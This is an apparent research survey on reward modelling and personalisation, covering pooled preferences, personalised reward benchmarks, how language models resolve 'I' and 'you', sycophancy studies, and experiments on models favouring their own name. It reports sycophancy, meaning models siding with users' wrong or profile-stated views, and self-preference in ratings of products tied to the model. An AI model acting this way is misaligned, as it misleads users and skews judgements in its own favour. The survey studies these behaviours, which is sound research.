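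Pooling sometimes does no harm. The paper proves that the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value if hidden context shifts each option's value by an independent random amount, drawn from the same distribution, whose shape meets a mild condition. An allergy does not meet these assumptions, because it greatly lowers the value of one dish and does not change the others.

Real training meets the theorem's conditions only roughly. The data are finite, developers choose which pairs to show, and a neural network cannot give every response an arbitrary score. In a small simulation, though, the scores a model learned through ordinary training closely followed the Borda count.

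### Detecting that people disagree

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which learns a range of scores for each option instead of a single score. In one version, the model gives each option a mean μ and a standard deviation s. The probability that option a beats option b is Φ((μₐ − μ_b)/√(sₐ² + s_b²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version spreads probability over a fixed list of score levels. In the canteen, the peanut dish should end up with a wide range, and more data would not narrow it because the range represents disagreement.

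The paper measures disagreement across a dataset with r², the share of the variation in scores that the options themselves account for. A low r² means hidden context matters a great deal. The paper tests this on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which annotators judged half of the pairs by which response was more helpful and honest, and half by which was less harmful. The model's input did not include which criterion applied to each pair. For the version with means and standard deviations, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness half and 0.77 on the harmlessness half, but only 0.53 on the two together.

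Developers can make an assistant more cautious by judging each response by the bottom 1% of its range. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on prompts designed to trick assistants into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the whole dataset scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of these prompts. The version with score levels did so for 13% when it used the cautious rule. On harmless prompts, it picked the more helpful answer 66% of the time, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

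In the canteen, the same caution would lead the assistant to recommend rice to everyone. That is far better than making thirty per cent of customers ill, but the other seventy per cent lose the dish they wanted. A wide range shows that peanuts are bad for some people, but not which people. If Alice and Bob swapped allergies, the pooled records would be the same, and so would the model. The method also treats each option's range as independent of the others, so it cannot represent that the same people avoid the peanut dish and the satay sauce. In HH-RLHF, the hidden context it detected was the criterion used to compare responses, so the result is only indirect evidence about differences between people.

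### What developers ask annotators

One might object that annotators often do not report what they want for themselves. If developers ask which response is better in general, the annotators are like examiners marking the same essay, and it is not a mistake to pool their judgments without recording who made each one.

The instructions for HH-RLHF support this objection, because whether a response is honest or harmful is not a question about what the annotator wants. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) summarizes that project's task as "choose best response between two options", which does not mention the annotator either. Other instructions ask for a personal preference. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about people, the instructions were to "Judge purely on which response you would prefer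 to receive as a user." If developers pooled those answers as verdicts on which response is better, they would be making the error at issue. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this happens regularly, because common practice conflates judgements by a particular norm with what people prefer all things considered.

However, instructions do not fully control what people judge. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) suspect that people comparing short clips of behaviour can judge by either the decision or its outcome, and that training or interface design can influence which they use. The two can differ, as when someone makes the poor decision to buy a lottery ticket and wins.

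Some prompts also have no generally best answer. To judge replies to "What should I eat?", an annotator has to imagine someone eating, and many will imagine a person without allergies, quite possibly themselves. The best general reply may be to ask about allergies first, but annotators can choose that reply only if it is one of the two they are shown. The objection therefore holds for arithmetic, honesty and most questions about harm, where the right verdict does not depend on who is asking, but fails for advice about food and any other request where it does.

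### Adding the person to the score

The obvious repair is to give the reward model information p about the person and learn r(x, y, p). The Bradley–Terry loss stays the same except that p now appears in both scores, so training minimises the sum of −log σ(r(x, y⁺, p) − r(x, y⁻, p)). In the canteen example, p would only need to record whether someone is allergic. The model could then rank peanuts first for people without the allergy and rice first for people with it. Developers have tried several kinds of p.

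| What p is | Example | What the model has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| An identifier | "User 24" | Everything, from that user's own choices |
| A profile | Age, interests, earlier posts | What these facts imply for this question |
| Past choices | Ten earlier comparisons | The taste that explains why each winner won |
| A written rubric | "Suggests drinks without caffeine" | Whether a response meets it |

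An identifier is useless for someone who was not in the training data. For example, the original version of a method called PAL learns a separate set of weights for each known user. To use PAL on new people, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, replaced the stored weights with a network that predicts weights from a person's five most recent posts.

A reward model can also ignore p. Some methods compress a person's past choices into a short list of numbers, which the reward model takes as input. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning*, found that this list can end up containing no information about the user. One reason they give is that the reward model can often fit its training data using only the prompt and the response. In that case, r(x, y, p) reduces to r(x, y).

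Choices provide no common scale for comparing one person's likings with another's, and adding p does not supply one. *From Approximation to Emergence* proves that adding the same constant to the scores of every response to a prompt does not change the predicted choices. The same reasoning applies to p because every comparison is between two responses for one person, so adding 100 to all of Bob's scores would not change the training loss.

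The model also has only one variable for a person, p, which describes whoever holds the preference. When Alice asks for a seat for her mother, p describes Alice, so any information about her mother has to come from the prompt.

### A benchmark for personal answers

Ma and colleagues built Personalized RewardBench to test how well reward models pick the answer a particular person wants. Each of its 2,830 questions about arts, lifestyle and society comes from a different person and has a rubric listing what that person wanted from an answer. For each question, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that followed the rubric and one designed to avoid it. A reward model is right if it scores the first answer higher.

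The best result in any of the three subject areas was 75.94%, with Gemini 3 Flash itself as the judge. The models in this comparison received no information about the person, so the figure measures how often the person wanted the answer that seems better in general. Ma and colleagues give a similar explanation. For example, one person's rubric asked for advice on communicating with a supervisor, which anyone might expect from a good answer.

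The pairs also differ a little in general quality. Human annotators gave the chosen answers average marks of 4.84 to 4.93 out of 5 for meeting the rubric, and the rejected ones 1.44 to 1.49. The rejected answers also scored lower for helpfulness, at 4.30 to 4.55 against 4.89 to 4.97, although Ma and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of answer differ only in personal fit. A simple classifier given only how often each answer used words such as "the" and "of" picked the chosen answer 61% to 65% of the time. But the reward models did about as well after another model had reworded every answer, so they were probably not relying on wording alone.

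When Ma and colleagues added a profile made of ten of the person's past posts to the input, ordinary reward models became less accurate. They then trained a separate model to turn the profile into a rubric and gave the reward models the rubric instead. Accuracy recovered and often rose above the level without a profile.

Training reward models to use profiles had mixed results. Ma and colleagues compared five methods in the three subject areas. With an 8-billion-parameter base model, a profile helped in 12 of 15 cases. With a 3-billion-parameter one, the two most accurate methods did slightly worse with a profile. On lifestyle questions, for example, the accuracy of the plain Bradley–Terry version fell from 71.15% to 68.55%.

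Gemini 3 Flash was right 98% to 99% of the time when given the true rubrics. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the rubrics were also used to produce the answers, which made them close to an answer key. Still, the result shows that a model can apply a person's wishes when they are spelled out, and that most of the difficulty is in inferring them from a profile.

Because each person contributes one question, the benchmark cannot show whether a model would rank the same two answers differently for two people. High accuracy would not show this either. In the canteen, a model that ignores who is choosing still predicts the choice between peanuts and rice correctly 70% of the time, because it is right about everyone except those who are allergic to peanuts.

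*PersonaFeedback* (2025) comes closer by testing reward models with and without a profile. In all 10,000 of its training pairs, a language model wrote the chosen answer with the person's profile and the rejected answer without it. Training on these pairs improved scores on personalisation benchmarks, but a reward model could learn from them that personal details are good in themselves.

### People do not always want a personal answer

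*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested whether people agree. Its 87 participants supplied questions from their ChatGPT histories, along with facts about themselves and recent events in their lives. For each question, a language model wrote one answer using nine of these memories and another without them, and the participant chose between the two. The researchers had picked questions for which the memories made a substantial difference.

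When the model was instructed to use memories where appropriate, participants preferred the answer with memories in 38.7% of comparisons and the answer without them in 41.9%. The rest were ties. When the model was instructed to use memories wherever it could, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%.

Showing Skywork-Reward-V2, a ready-made reward model, memories about a participant changed its scores a great deal but did not bring them closer to what the participant wanted. On the 291 pairs for which participants had a clear preference, they favoured the answer that used memories 45.0% of the time. The model favoured that answer 81.1% of the time when it could see the memories and 19.6% of the time when it could not. With the memories visible, it agreed with participants on 52.9% of pairs, less than the 55.0% it would have got by always picking the answer without memories. Agreement rose to 58.8%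 when it could not see them.

The paper's own reward model, R(q, y, M), scores an answer y to a question q given the memories M. A language model reads examples of participants' choices and proposes criteria that might explain them. One run produced twelve, including how relevant the memories are, whether the answer's assumptions about the person are justified, and how long the answer is. Another step learns how much weight to give each criterion. The resulting model predicted 72.8% of the clear preferences of people who were not in the training data. Participants were not much more consistent with their own earlier choices. Ten of them repeated some of their judgements three days later, and when their first preference had been strong, they chose the same side 73.9% of the time.

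Much of this accuracy has little to do with memory. The two largest weights were for having more headings and being longer, and the criteria that ignore memory reached 67.0% accuracy on their own. Participants' preferences also depended on which language model wrote the answers. They usually preferred the answer written without memories when Gemini wrote the pair, but leaned toward the one written with memories when Claude did. The paper's figures imply that always picking the usual winner for the model that wrote the pair, using no other information, would be right about 64% of the time.

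The weights are also the same for everyone. The model has learned how people in general like an assistant to use what it remembers, and it applies that to Alice's memories. This is useful, and it works for people the model has never met. But if Alice enjoys being reminded of her holidays and Bob finds it creepy, the model can't account for the difference unless one of their memories mentions it.

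### Swapping the person

The direct test of a reward model is to score the same reply for Alice and then for Bob. The test needs a second reply for comparison, because a change in a single reply's score might only reflect the constant that training does not determine. For the question about what to drink, let m(p) = r(x, coffee, p) − r(x, tea, p). A model that preserves who holds each preference should give m(Alice) > 0 and m(Bob) < 0.

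No published experiment appears to have tested this for a standard reward model with two real people who disagree. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Using Context Is Not Enough*. They studied reward models that receive a simulated user's past comparisons as text in the prompt. They swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in that history without changing the wording of the responses. The history now described someone with the opposite tastes, yet 85.95% of the predictions that had been correct before the change stayed the same.

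The models did use the history. On one dataset, adding it raised one of the two models' training accuracy from 48% to 97%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions a user had asked before. A model could then recognise Alice by her questions without learning from her answers. Both models were very small, with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. They were right only 51% to 60% of the time on new data, so they had learned little about these users that the reversal could disrupt. Larger models might do better.

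Wang and colleagues also propose a remedy that stores each user's history as a small adjustment to the model's weights. Each past comparison shifts the weights to raise the scores of responses like the chosen one and lower those of responses like the rejected one. Reversing all the labels therefore reverses the adjustment, which changed 77.81% of correct predictions. The method raised accuracy on new data to between 61% and 75%.

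Other experiments change something close to the person, such as the request. For *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) wrote four answers to each question in different styles, then four versions of the question, each suited to one answer. One version asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, for example, and another for an explanation to give teenagers at a safety workshop. The best of 24 reward models ranked the right answer first 49.27% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A model could fail this test by missing details in the request, even if it could tell people apart.

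*EMPA* (2026) does change the person, though the people are fictional characters. It scores how well a reply supports someone emotionally, given a description of what that person needs. When the researchers kept the reply and swapped the person's priorities, the score fell in 72.5% of 251 cases, as it should if the reply had suited the original person. The median fall was 0.17 and the average was 1.22, so a minority of cases account for most of the effect. Unlike most reward models, this scoring system was designed to depend on the person.

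Assistants can react far more strongly to a preference that someone states in words. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) examined answers that had flattered users by siding with the views in their profiles. When the researchers reversed the view in the profile, 94.8% of those answers switched sides. That is a fault in an assistant that should give an honest opinion, but it shows that a language model can track whose view it has been given. The reward models in Wang and colleagues' test had the harder task of inferring a preference from labels, and they were also much smaller, so these results do not show which difference matters more.

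A reward model that passed the swap test might still not produce an assistant that treats Alice and Bob differently. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025) tested methods of personalising assistants by comparing the assistants' answers with ones that real users had written. Some reward models were 20 percentage points more accurate than others at predicting users' choices, yet the assistants they guided produced answers of almost the same quality. For language models with at least 3 billion parameters, showing the model examples from the user's history worked better than guiding it with a reward model.

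## Do language models track who "I" is and who said what?

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model, so the reward model starts with whatever ability the language model has to work out who "I" is. The tests of this ability were run on language models, mostly finished assistants, and none were run on a reward model.

In English, "I" refers to whoever is speaking or writing, as Kaplan's rule requires, except inside quotation marks, where it refers to the person quoted. If Alice types "Bob says that I need coffee", "I" refers to Alice, but if she types "Bob says, 'I need coffee'", it refers to Bob. The assistant's knowledge of who likes coffee should not change either reading.

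Oğuz, Bakman and Yaldiz (2025), in *Un-considering Contextual Information*, tested whether models follow this rule. Their English Indexical Dataset has 1,600 questions, 400 each on "I", "you", "here" and "tomorrow". For each word, 100 sentences appear with and without quotation marks, and each follows one of two short stories that make different readings seem natural. One example sentence is *Peter says that I am smart*. If the story describes Peter as arrogant, a reader may expect him to praise himself, and if it describes him as kind, to praise the narrator. The right answer depends only on the quotation marks. The models chose between two answers, so guessing would be right half the time.

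| Word | Correct without quotation marks | Correct with quotation marks |
|---|---|---|
| "I" | 99% on average | Over 94% for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, 89% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet; for DeepSeek V3, 17% with one kind of story and at best 78% |
| "you" | Generally lower than for "I", though 92% for Gemini 1.5 Pro | Lower still for every model |
| "here" | Over 96% with one kind of story, under 2% with the other | Over 97% for DeepSeek V3, but only over 37% for GPT-4o |
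| "tomorrow" | 100% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% for the same two models |

For "tomorrow", Claude and Gemini always chose the day after the narrator was speaking, so they got every unquoted sentence right and every quoted one wrong. A model could likewise get a high score on unquoted "I" by always answering "the narrator". The results on quoted sentences rule that out for three of the four models, but DeepSeek V3 does seem to have leaned towards that answer.

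Oğuz and colleagues looked only at the models' answers, so they cannot say why success with "I" does not carry over to "you". A plausible reason is that a model must identify the speaker to interpret "I", which a story usually makes easy, but must identify the listener to interpret "you". That listener may not be part of the story, while the conversation reported in it has a second listener who is.

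The difference matters for working out who should benefit from a request. If Alice types "Bob told me that you should have the last cup," then "you" strictly refers to the assistant. If she puts Bob's words in quotation marks, as in "Bob told me, 'You should have the last cup,'" it refers to Alice. An assistant could know that Alice is typing and still get the beneficiary wrong.

An earlier paper, *Do LLMs Recognize me, When I is not me* (Oğuz, Ciftci and Bakman, 2024), found that models had trouble even with "I" in Turkish. In some Turkish sentences like "Burak thinks that I graduated", the word for "I" can refer to Burak even without quotation marks, and listeners use context to decide. In others, where a suffix turns the second verb into a noun, it can refer only to the speaker. The paper's 156 questions covered both kinds of sentence. GPT-4 was right 88% of the time when the answer depended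 on context, but 55% when the grammar allowed only the speaker. Its average of 72% was below the 75% it would have got by always answering "the speaker". One of the three verbs tested was "to want", and with that verb the same mistake would misidentify who the wish was meant to benefit.

The later paper suggests that models had seen less Turkish text, and that the task was harder because the test sentences omitted the word for "I", as Turkish allows, and marked it only in the verb ending. But GPT-4's mistakes in Turkish also resemble the later models' mistakes with English "here". The story significantly affected GPT-4's answers, while the type of sentence did not. In both languages, models sometimes chose what seemed likely in the story even though the grammar determined the answer.

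Newer models have replaced all four that took the English test, and nobody appears to have published a repeat with current ones. The closest recent evidence is an experiment in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), which tests whether models can track what characters believe. One character has a false belief, a second knows the truth, and the model has to report what the second thinks the first believes. Models trained to follow instructions pass from about 7 billion parameters upwards, and the best current models made no errors. So current assistants can keep track of who thinks what in a simple story, but this does not establish that they interpret "you" and "here" correctly.

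### Telling the user's words from the model's own

In "I want coffee", "I" refers to Alice if the sentence is in her message and to the assistant if it is in the assistant's reply. To interpret "I", the model has to connect the words with the right label in the conversation template, which marks text as system (usually the developer's instructions), user or assistant.

*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tested how 25 models represent this difference. All are open-weight, so anyone can download them and inspect their internal computations. The researchers placed each of 150 neutral descriptions, none containing "I" or "you", in an assistant message, a user message and a system message, so that only the label and its formatting changed. The models had not written these texts, so a model's "own message" here means one that the conversation labels as the assistant's.

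A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer represents a piece of text as a long list of numbers. Li and colleagues measured the distance D between the representations of the same text under different labels. For the assistant version they calculated

R(assistant) = D(user, system) ÷ the average of D(assistant, user) and D(assistant, system)

Suppose the user and system versions are 2 apart and the assistant version is 10 from each. R(assistant) is then 2/10, or 0.2, while the ratios for the user and system versions are both 10/6, or about 1.7. A low ratio means that a version is far from the other two relative to the distance between them. A layer has what the paper calls a self-index if the assistant's ratio is the lowest of the three for at least 80% of the texts held out for testing. A model has a self-index if any layer after the first third of its depth has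 one.

Thirteen of the 25 models had a self-index. The researchers also asked each model whether the assistant, the user or the system had written the message before the question. Seven models counted as recognising their own messages because they answered "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for those than for anyone else's. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, gave "you" a probability of 77% for its own messages and at most 7% for the others. All seven had a self-index, which would have a probability of 0.4% if the two abilities were unrelated. The other six models with a self-index did not recognise their own messages, so a self-index alone is not enough for recognition.

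To find out whether models use the mark, Li and colleagues edited it. At each layer, they found the eight directions in which a model's own message differed most from the same text in a user message. They then replaced the values in those directions with the user version's values and changed nothing else. They tested six models, one of them both with and without written reasoning. In all seven cases, the rate at which the model claimed its own message fell to 7% or less.

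The reverse edit made every model more likely to label a user's message as its own, though in the weakest case it closed only 9% of the gap. Editing eight random directions changed the rate by at most 15 percentage points. The edited models could still report the last number in a message and multiply two numbers, so the edits had not simply damaged them.

The researchers also devised a guessing game in which nobody asks who wrote anything. The writer of a message says they have thought of a secret number. The model should tell the user to guess if the message is its own, and should guess if the message is the user's. Only some of the models could play the game properly. In each of those, at least one edit changed the role the model took in the predicted direction, and none changed it in the opposite direction.

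Some of this ability depends on formatting. Qwen3.8-27B's chat format normally adds an empty reasoning section to the assistant's messages. When the researchers left that section out, the model's probability of attributing its own messages to itself fell from 79% to 10%. If it could reason in writing before answering, it still attributed 63% of them to itself.

These results suggest how a model could adopt a user's want as its own. If it treated Alice's "I want coffee" as something it had written, the "I" would refer to the model, as in the self-adopted reading. But the study does not test preferences, and none of its texts contain the word "I". A direct test would put the assistant's mark on Alice's sentence and ask the model who wants coffee. Even a working self-index would not separate Alice from Bob if both wrote in the user's turn, because it only distinguishes the model from everyone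 else.

Preference training can itself cause a model to confuse its own role in a conversation with someone else's. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a model trained with its method sometimes replied as a character in the user's story. If Alice described a quarrel with Bob, for example, the model might answer as Bob. The paper names the training objective as the suspected cause and reports that another round of training, which favoured replies in the assistant's voice, substantially reduced the problem.

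### "I believe" and "Mary believes"

A model may correctly identify who is speaking and still treat what that person says differently from a report about somebody else. The best-known evidence comes from KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Evaluation), a set of 13,000 questions by Mirac Suzgun, James Zou and colleagues. In one task, the model is told "I believe that X" and must answer the question "Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is yes, whether or not X is true.

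The version published in November 2025 covered 24 models, and many answers depended on whether the stated belief was true. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) reports that models released from GPT-4o onwards were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a user's true one. When the belief was a third person's, as in "Mary believes that...", their accuracy fell by only 1.6%. For older models, the figures were 38.6% for the user's beliefs and 15.5% for a third person's.

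Zou gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). He tells ChatGPT that he believes humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction he believes they use. ChatGPT explains that this is a myth and does not tell him what he believes.

These models seem to keep track of who "I" is. Confusion about "I" would affect how they handle true beliefs as well as false ones, and a model that could not tell the user from Mary would have no basis for treating their beliefs so differently.

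Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, found a better explanation. They tested 10 open-weight models on the same 1,000 statements, half of them false, with 18 ways of expressing the belief. Models were 28 percentage points more accurate on true claims than on false ones with "I believe", and 50 points more accurate with "I vaguely remember". With "I seriously doubt", they were 14 points more accurate on false claims. A user who doubts a false claim is right, so the model has no error to correct.

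The models' written reasoning also supported this. In 43% of sampled responses, the models mainly checked whether the claim was true. When the claim was false, these responses were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest. When Nguyen and Salim told the models not to check the facts, accuracy on false claims rose from 48% to 81% for "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain". Telling them to check the facts lowered it to 37%.

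The models could therefore usually identify the user's belief, but they often answered whether the claim was true instead. Some of the remaining errors may have been mistakes about who "I" was. The experiment did not include third-person versions or closed models, so it does not show why models handled Mary's false beliefs better. Perhaps models are less likely to correct Mary because she is not there to read the answer.

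This kind of error can also lead an assistant to misjudge what someone wants. Ben, the shopper, mistook anchovies for tuna. The assistant should tell him what is in his can, but it also needs to remember his false belief to work out that he wants tuna.

### Agreeing more with "I" than with "they"

Language models also make the opposite mistake of agreeing with users who are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested seven small models for this, using multiple-choice questions from academic subjects. When a user said "I believe the right answer is..." and named a wrong answer, the models chose that answer 63.7% of the time on average.

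They then compared opinions in the first and third person. In one version, the user claimed to be a professor of computer science and gave an opinion beginning "I believe". In the other, the same opinion came from "a professor of computer science" and began "they believe". All seven models agreed more often with the first-person version, by 13.6% on average. Whether the user claimed to be an expert or a beginner made little difference.

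The researchers also looked for the effect inside the models. At each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, they estimated the answer the model would give if it stopped there, and measured how much a stated opinion changed that answer. In most of the 32 layers, the opinion had little effect, whether it was stated in the first person or the third. From about layer 24 onwards, both versions had an effect, and the first-person one was larger. In the last layer, the average representations of comparable first-person and third-person prompts were almost unrelated.

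When the researchers replaced Llama's late-layer activity with activity from a prompt that contained no opinion, sycophancy dropped by 36%, which confirmed that those layers affect whether the model agrees. The researchers also showed that the model represents the "I" and "they" versions differently, but they did not swap activity between the two, so they did not show that this difference in the late layers causes the extra agreement. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) cites another controlled experiment in which first-person wording increased sycophancy.

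Giving less weight to a third person's opinion can be reasonable. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, tested 19 ways of introducing a false claim on 18 models. Reports such as "My brother believes the capital of France is London" were among the least persuasive. The speaker has not claimed that London is the capital, and may well think the brother is wrong. Commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France", which do present the claim as true, were among the most persuasive.

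The user's opinion also does not always carry the most weight. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) gave 14 open-weight models about 42,000 factual questions, accompanied by right or wrong opinions phrased in 21 ways. The most damaging wording was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When X was wrong, it cut accuracy from 57% to 28%. The next most damaging was "An expert in this area said the answer is X", which lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points. This wording did more harm than a user's own claim to be an expert, whereas Wang and colleagues found the reverse for professors. The newer study used different models, asked open-ended questions, and wrote that the expert "said" the answer, while the earlier one wrote that professors "believe" it. Any of these differences could explain the reversal. Among the outside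 sources, models gave the least weight to another AI.

The large effect of "we" may come partly from what the word refers to. If "we" includes the model, a person who says what we think has already answered the question "What do we think?", and the model may only be repeating that answer. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that this wording may change the task. They also tried "We think the answer is X. What do you think the answer is?" Only the full "we" version led to a loss of more than 16 points, so changing "we" to "you" in the question reduced the 29-point loss by at least 13 points.

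Some apparent deference may not depend on who holds the opinion. *Not One Belief* (2026) separates the user's disagreement, such as "I think you are wrong", from the alternative answer the user suggests. For short factual questions, the suggested answer accounted for almost all of the effect. A model might therefore repeat an answer mainly because it has just read it. Such repetition cannot explain why models agree more with "I believe" than with "they believe", because both versions contain the same answer.

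### When the user states a preference

Most of these experiments use factual questions, where agreeing with a wrong answer is a mistake. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) used 20 personal decisions, including what to name a cat and whether to have coffee or tea. When users said "I've settled on Luna" before asking whether Luna was the better name, 105 of 106 models agreed more often than when users stated no preference. The average increase was 24 percentage points.

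For a decision like this, agreeing may be the right response. If the cat is Alice's, her liking the name Luna is a good reason to choose it, and a much stronger one than if she were only reporting her neighbour's taste. Parikh did not include a third-person version, so the result does not show whether models make that distinction.

The models' agreement also depended on how the user expressed a preference, not just on which name the user preferred. Many newer models agreed less when the user asked, "Luna is the better choice, right?" than when the question was neutral. GPT-5.6-Luna agreed 28 points less with that wording but 48 points more with "I've settled on Luna", though the user's preference is clear in both.

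Parikh also compared versions of four open models from different stages of their training. In all four, the training that turned a text predictor into an assistant increased agreement with a stated choice. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the effect of a stated choice rose from 19 to 42 points during direct preference optimisation, which trains the assistant on comparisons without building a separate reward model. In this case, training on comparisons strengthened the model's tendency to side with the user.

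### Reference or deference?

The mistakes with "you", "here" and Turkish "I" are errors of reference, which are mistakes about whom a word or message concerns. So are the failures to recognise a message's source in the self-index study. The extra agreement with "I believe" is mainly an error of deference, which means giving someone's opinion more weight than it deserves. This error depends on getting the reference right, because a model can favour the user's opinion over a third person's only if it represents the two differently.

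KaBLE's false-belief results fit neither description well. The models usually identify whose belief it is, but they correct the user instead of reporting what the user thinks. The "we" result probably combines both errors, since "we" includes the model in the group whose opinion it has to report.

The deference these tests measure has a further limitation for learning preferences, because it favours whoever writes "I" in the user's message. None of the experiments replaced one user with another. A model that gives extra weight to "I've settled on coffee" when Alice types it may well do the same when Bob types it next. It would identify "I" correctly both times, but that would not show that it still attributed the first preference to Alice.

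## Do language models treat human self-interest as their own?

Language models learn from text in which people want coffee, money and long lives for themselves. If a model adopted these wants with itself in the writer's place, the self-adopted reading would be true of it. The forum essay on de se reference predicted something like this for machines that learn human values. Evidence for it has to show that a model favours outcomes in which the model itself does well, and that this comes from people's concern for themselves, since a company could also train its assistant to speak well of its own product. The main experiments examine language models and finished assistants, not reward models.

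### Pairing "me" with good words

In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) ran 72 experiments on eight models that newer ones have since replaced. In the basic experiment, they gave a model its own name and a rival's, such as GPT and Gemini, and asked it to write one of them after each word in a list that included "love", "peace", "hate" and "war". A pairing favoured the model if it put its own name with a good word or the rival's name with a bad one. A model with no preference would do this half the time. On the companies' public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured their own names in 87% to 98% of pairings.

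The preference vanished when the researchers reached GPT-4o through OpenAI's developer interface. There it favoured its own name in 51% of pairings against Claude and 53% against Gemini. The website apparently gives the model hidden instructions that begin by telling it that it is ChatGPT, and the developer interface does not. Without them, GPT-4o seemed unable to identify itself. When asked "Which version of Claude are you?", it answered that it was Claude 2.0.

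This let Lehr and colleagues assign the model an identity by adding one line to its instructions that gave either its real name or a rival's. They repeated the task 240 times for each combination. The table shows how often each model's pairings favoured its real name.

| Model | Rival | Told its real name | Told it is the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Gemini | 94% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | Claude | 91% | 0.4% |
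| Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT | 99% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude | 90% | 12% |

The preference mostly followed the identity that the model had been given, even when that identity was made up. When the researchers told models that they were Kingo, the models favoured Kingo and Ramp AI, the equally fictitious company that had supposedly trained it.

The paper measures the strength of these preferences with Cohen's d, which divides the average distance from an even split by the standard deviation of the answers. Psychologists usually call a d of 0.8 large. The website tests gave values from 1.1 to 5.2, and GPT-4o's preference for Gemini, when told that it was Gemini, reached 37.5. Values that high reflect the consistency of the answers more than the strength of the preference, since GPT-4o's answers in that test had a standard deviation of only about 1.3 percentage points. With the same standard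 deviation, a model that favoured itself in just 55% of pairings would still get a d of about 3.8.

Another version replaced the model's name with "me" and "myself", and the rival's with "not me" and "them". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash strongly preferred "me", even with no instructions about who they were, although GPT-4o was indifferent to "GPT". Castañeda's soldier could similarly want a medal for himself without wanting one for the hero of the battle. In both cases, the preference extends to the name or description only after someone says "You are ChatGPT" or "You are the hero".

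### From word pairings to wants

A model that had copied the human rule for "I" along with people's good opinion of themselves would be expected to show this pattern, but a chain of associations could also produce it without the model wanting anything. People write warmly about themselves, so the model associates "me" with good words. The instruction "You are Kingo" then connects "Kingo" with "me", and therefore with those good words.

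Praise near a model's name in its training text does not alone explain the preference. If it did, GPT-4o should have preferred "GPT" without being told who it was, and no model could have read praise of Kingo. Mentioning a name in the instructions is not enough either. When the instructions read "You are not ChatGPT", the preference for ChatGPT did not appear, and the rival often gained instead. Older associations still have some effect, though. Even when told that it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o paired good words with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, more often than with OpenAI's, Sam Altman. A useful further control would give the name Kingo to the user, to test whether the model favors itself in particular or anyone in the conversation.

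A word-association task cannot be used to distinguish an association from a goal, because the answers have no consequences for the model. The task also may not predict decisions. Lehr and colleagues point out that GPT-4o strongly associates men with male-dominated jobs in this task, but does not systematically favour men when choosing whom to hire.

They therefore tested decisions as well. In one case, the model rated a candidate for a marketing job who had praised one AI model and dismissed another. In the other two, it rated security software or a medical chatbot that ran on one of the models. In 20 of 24 comparisons, the models gave significantly higher ratings to the option connected with whichever model they had been told they were. For example, GPT-4o rated the safety of the medical chatbot on a seven-point scale:

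| GPT-4o's instructions | Chatbot runs on GPT | Chatbot runs on Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| "You are ChatGPT" | 4.77 | 4.61 |
| "You are Gemini" | 4.57 | 5.12 |

The job ratings can be explained without self-interest. An executive who asks ChatGPT for advice presumably uses ChatGPT, and a candidate who is dismissive of the company's tools may be a worse hire. This explanation does not apply to the chatbot, because its safety does not depend on which model the hospital consults. A higher chatbot rating could also lead a hospital to use more of the model, so this is the closest the study comes to giving a model something to gain. The paper raises the possibility that future models could enter tasks with a bias towards their own operation. Its experiments do not test that, because no model had to give anything up or break a rule to benefit itself.

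Role-play is harder to rule out. A model told that it is ChatGPT may act as it thinks the user expects ChatGPT to act. Lehr and colleagues added an instruction to be neutral and unbiased, reasoning that a model trying to please would then stop playing the role. Gemini's preference did not change, and GPT-4o's fell only slightly. But a model could stay in a role while trying to be neutral, just as an actor can play a vain man who sincerely believes he is being fair. Lehr and colleagues also note that nobody had assigned a role in the "me" version without instructions, but developers had already trained both models to answer as an assistant, which is a kind of role.

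### Preferences that change with the character

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences* takes up the question of roles from inside the models. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, offered two open-weight models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, pairs of tasks and let them choose which one to do. From the choices among 6,000 tasks, they fitted a utility μ for each task. They then recorded the model's internal activity x at the end of each request and looked for a list of weights w, and a constant b, that would predict the utility:

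μ ≈ w · x + b

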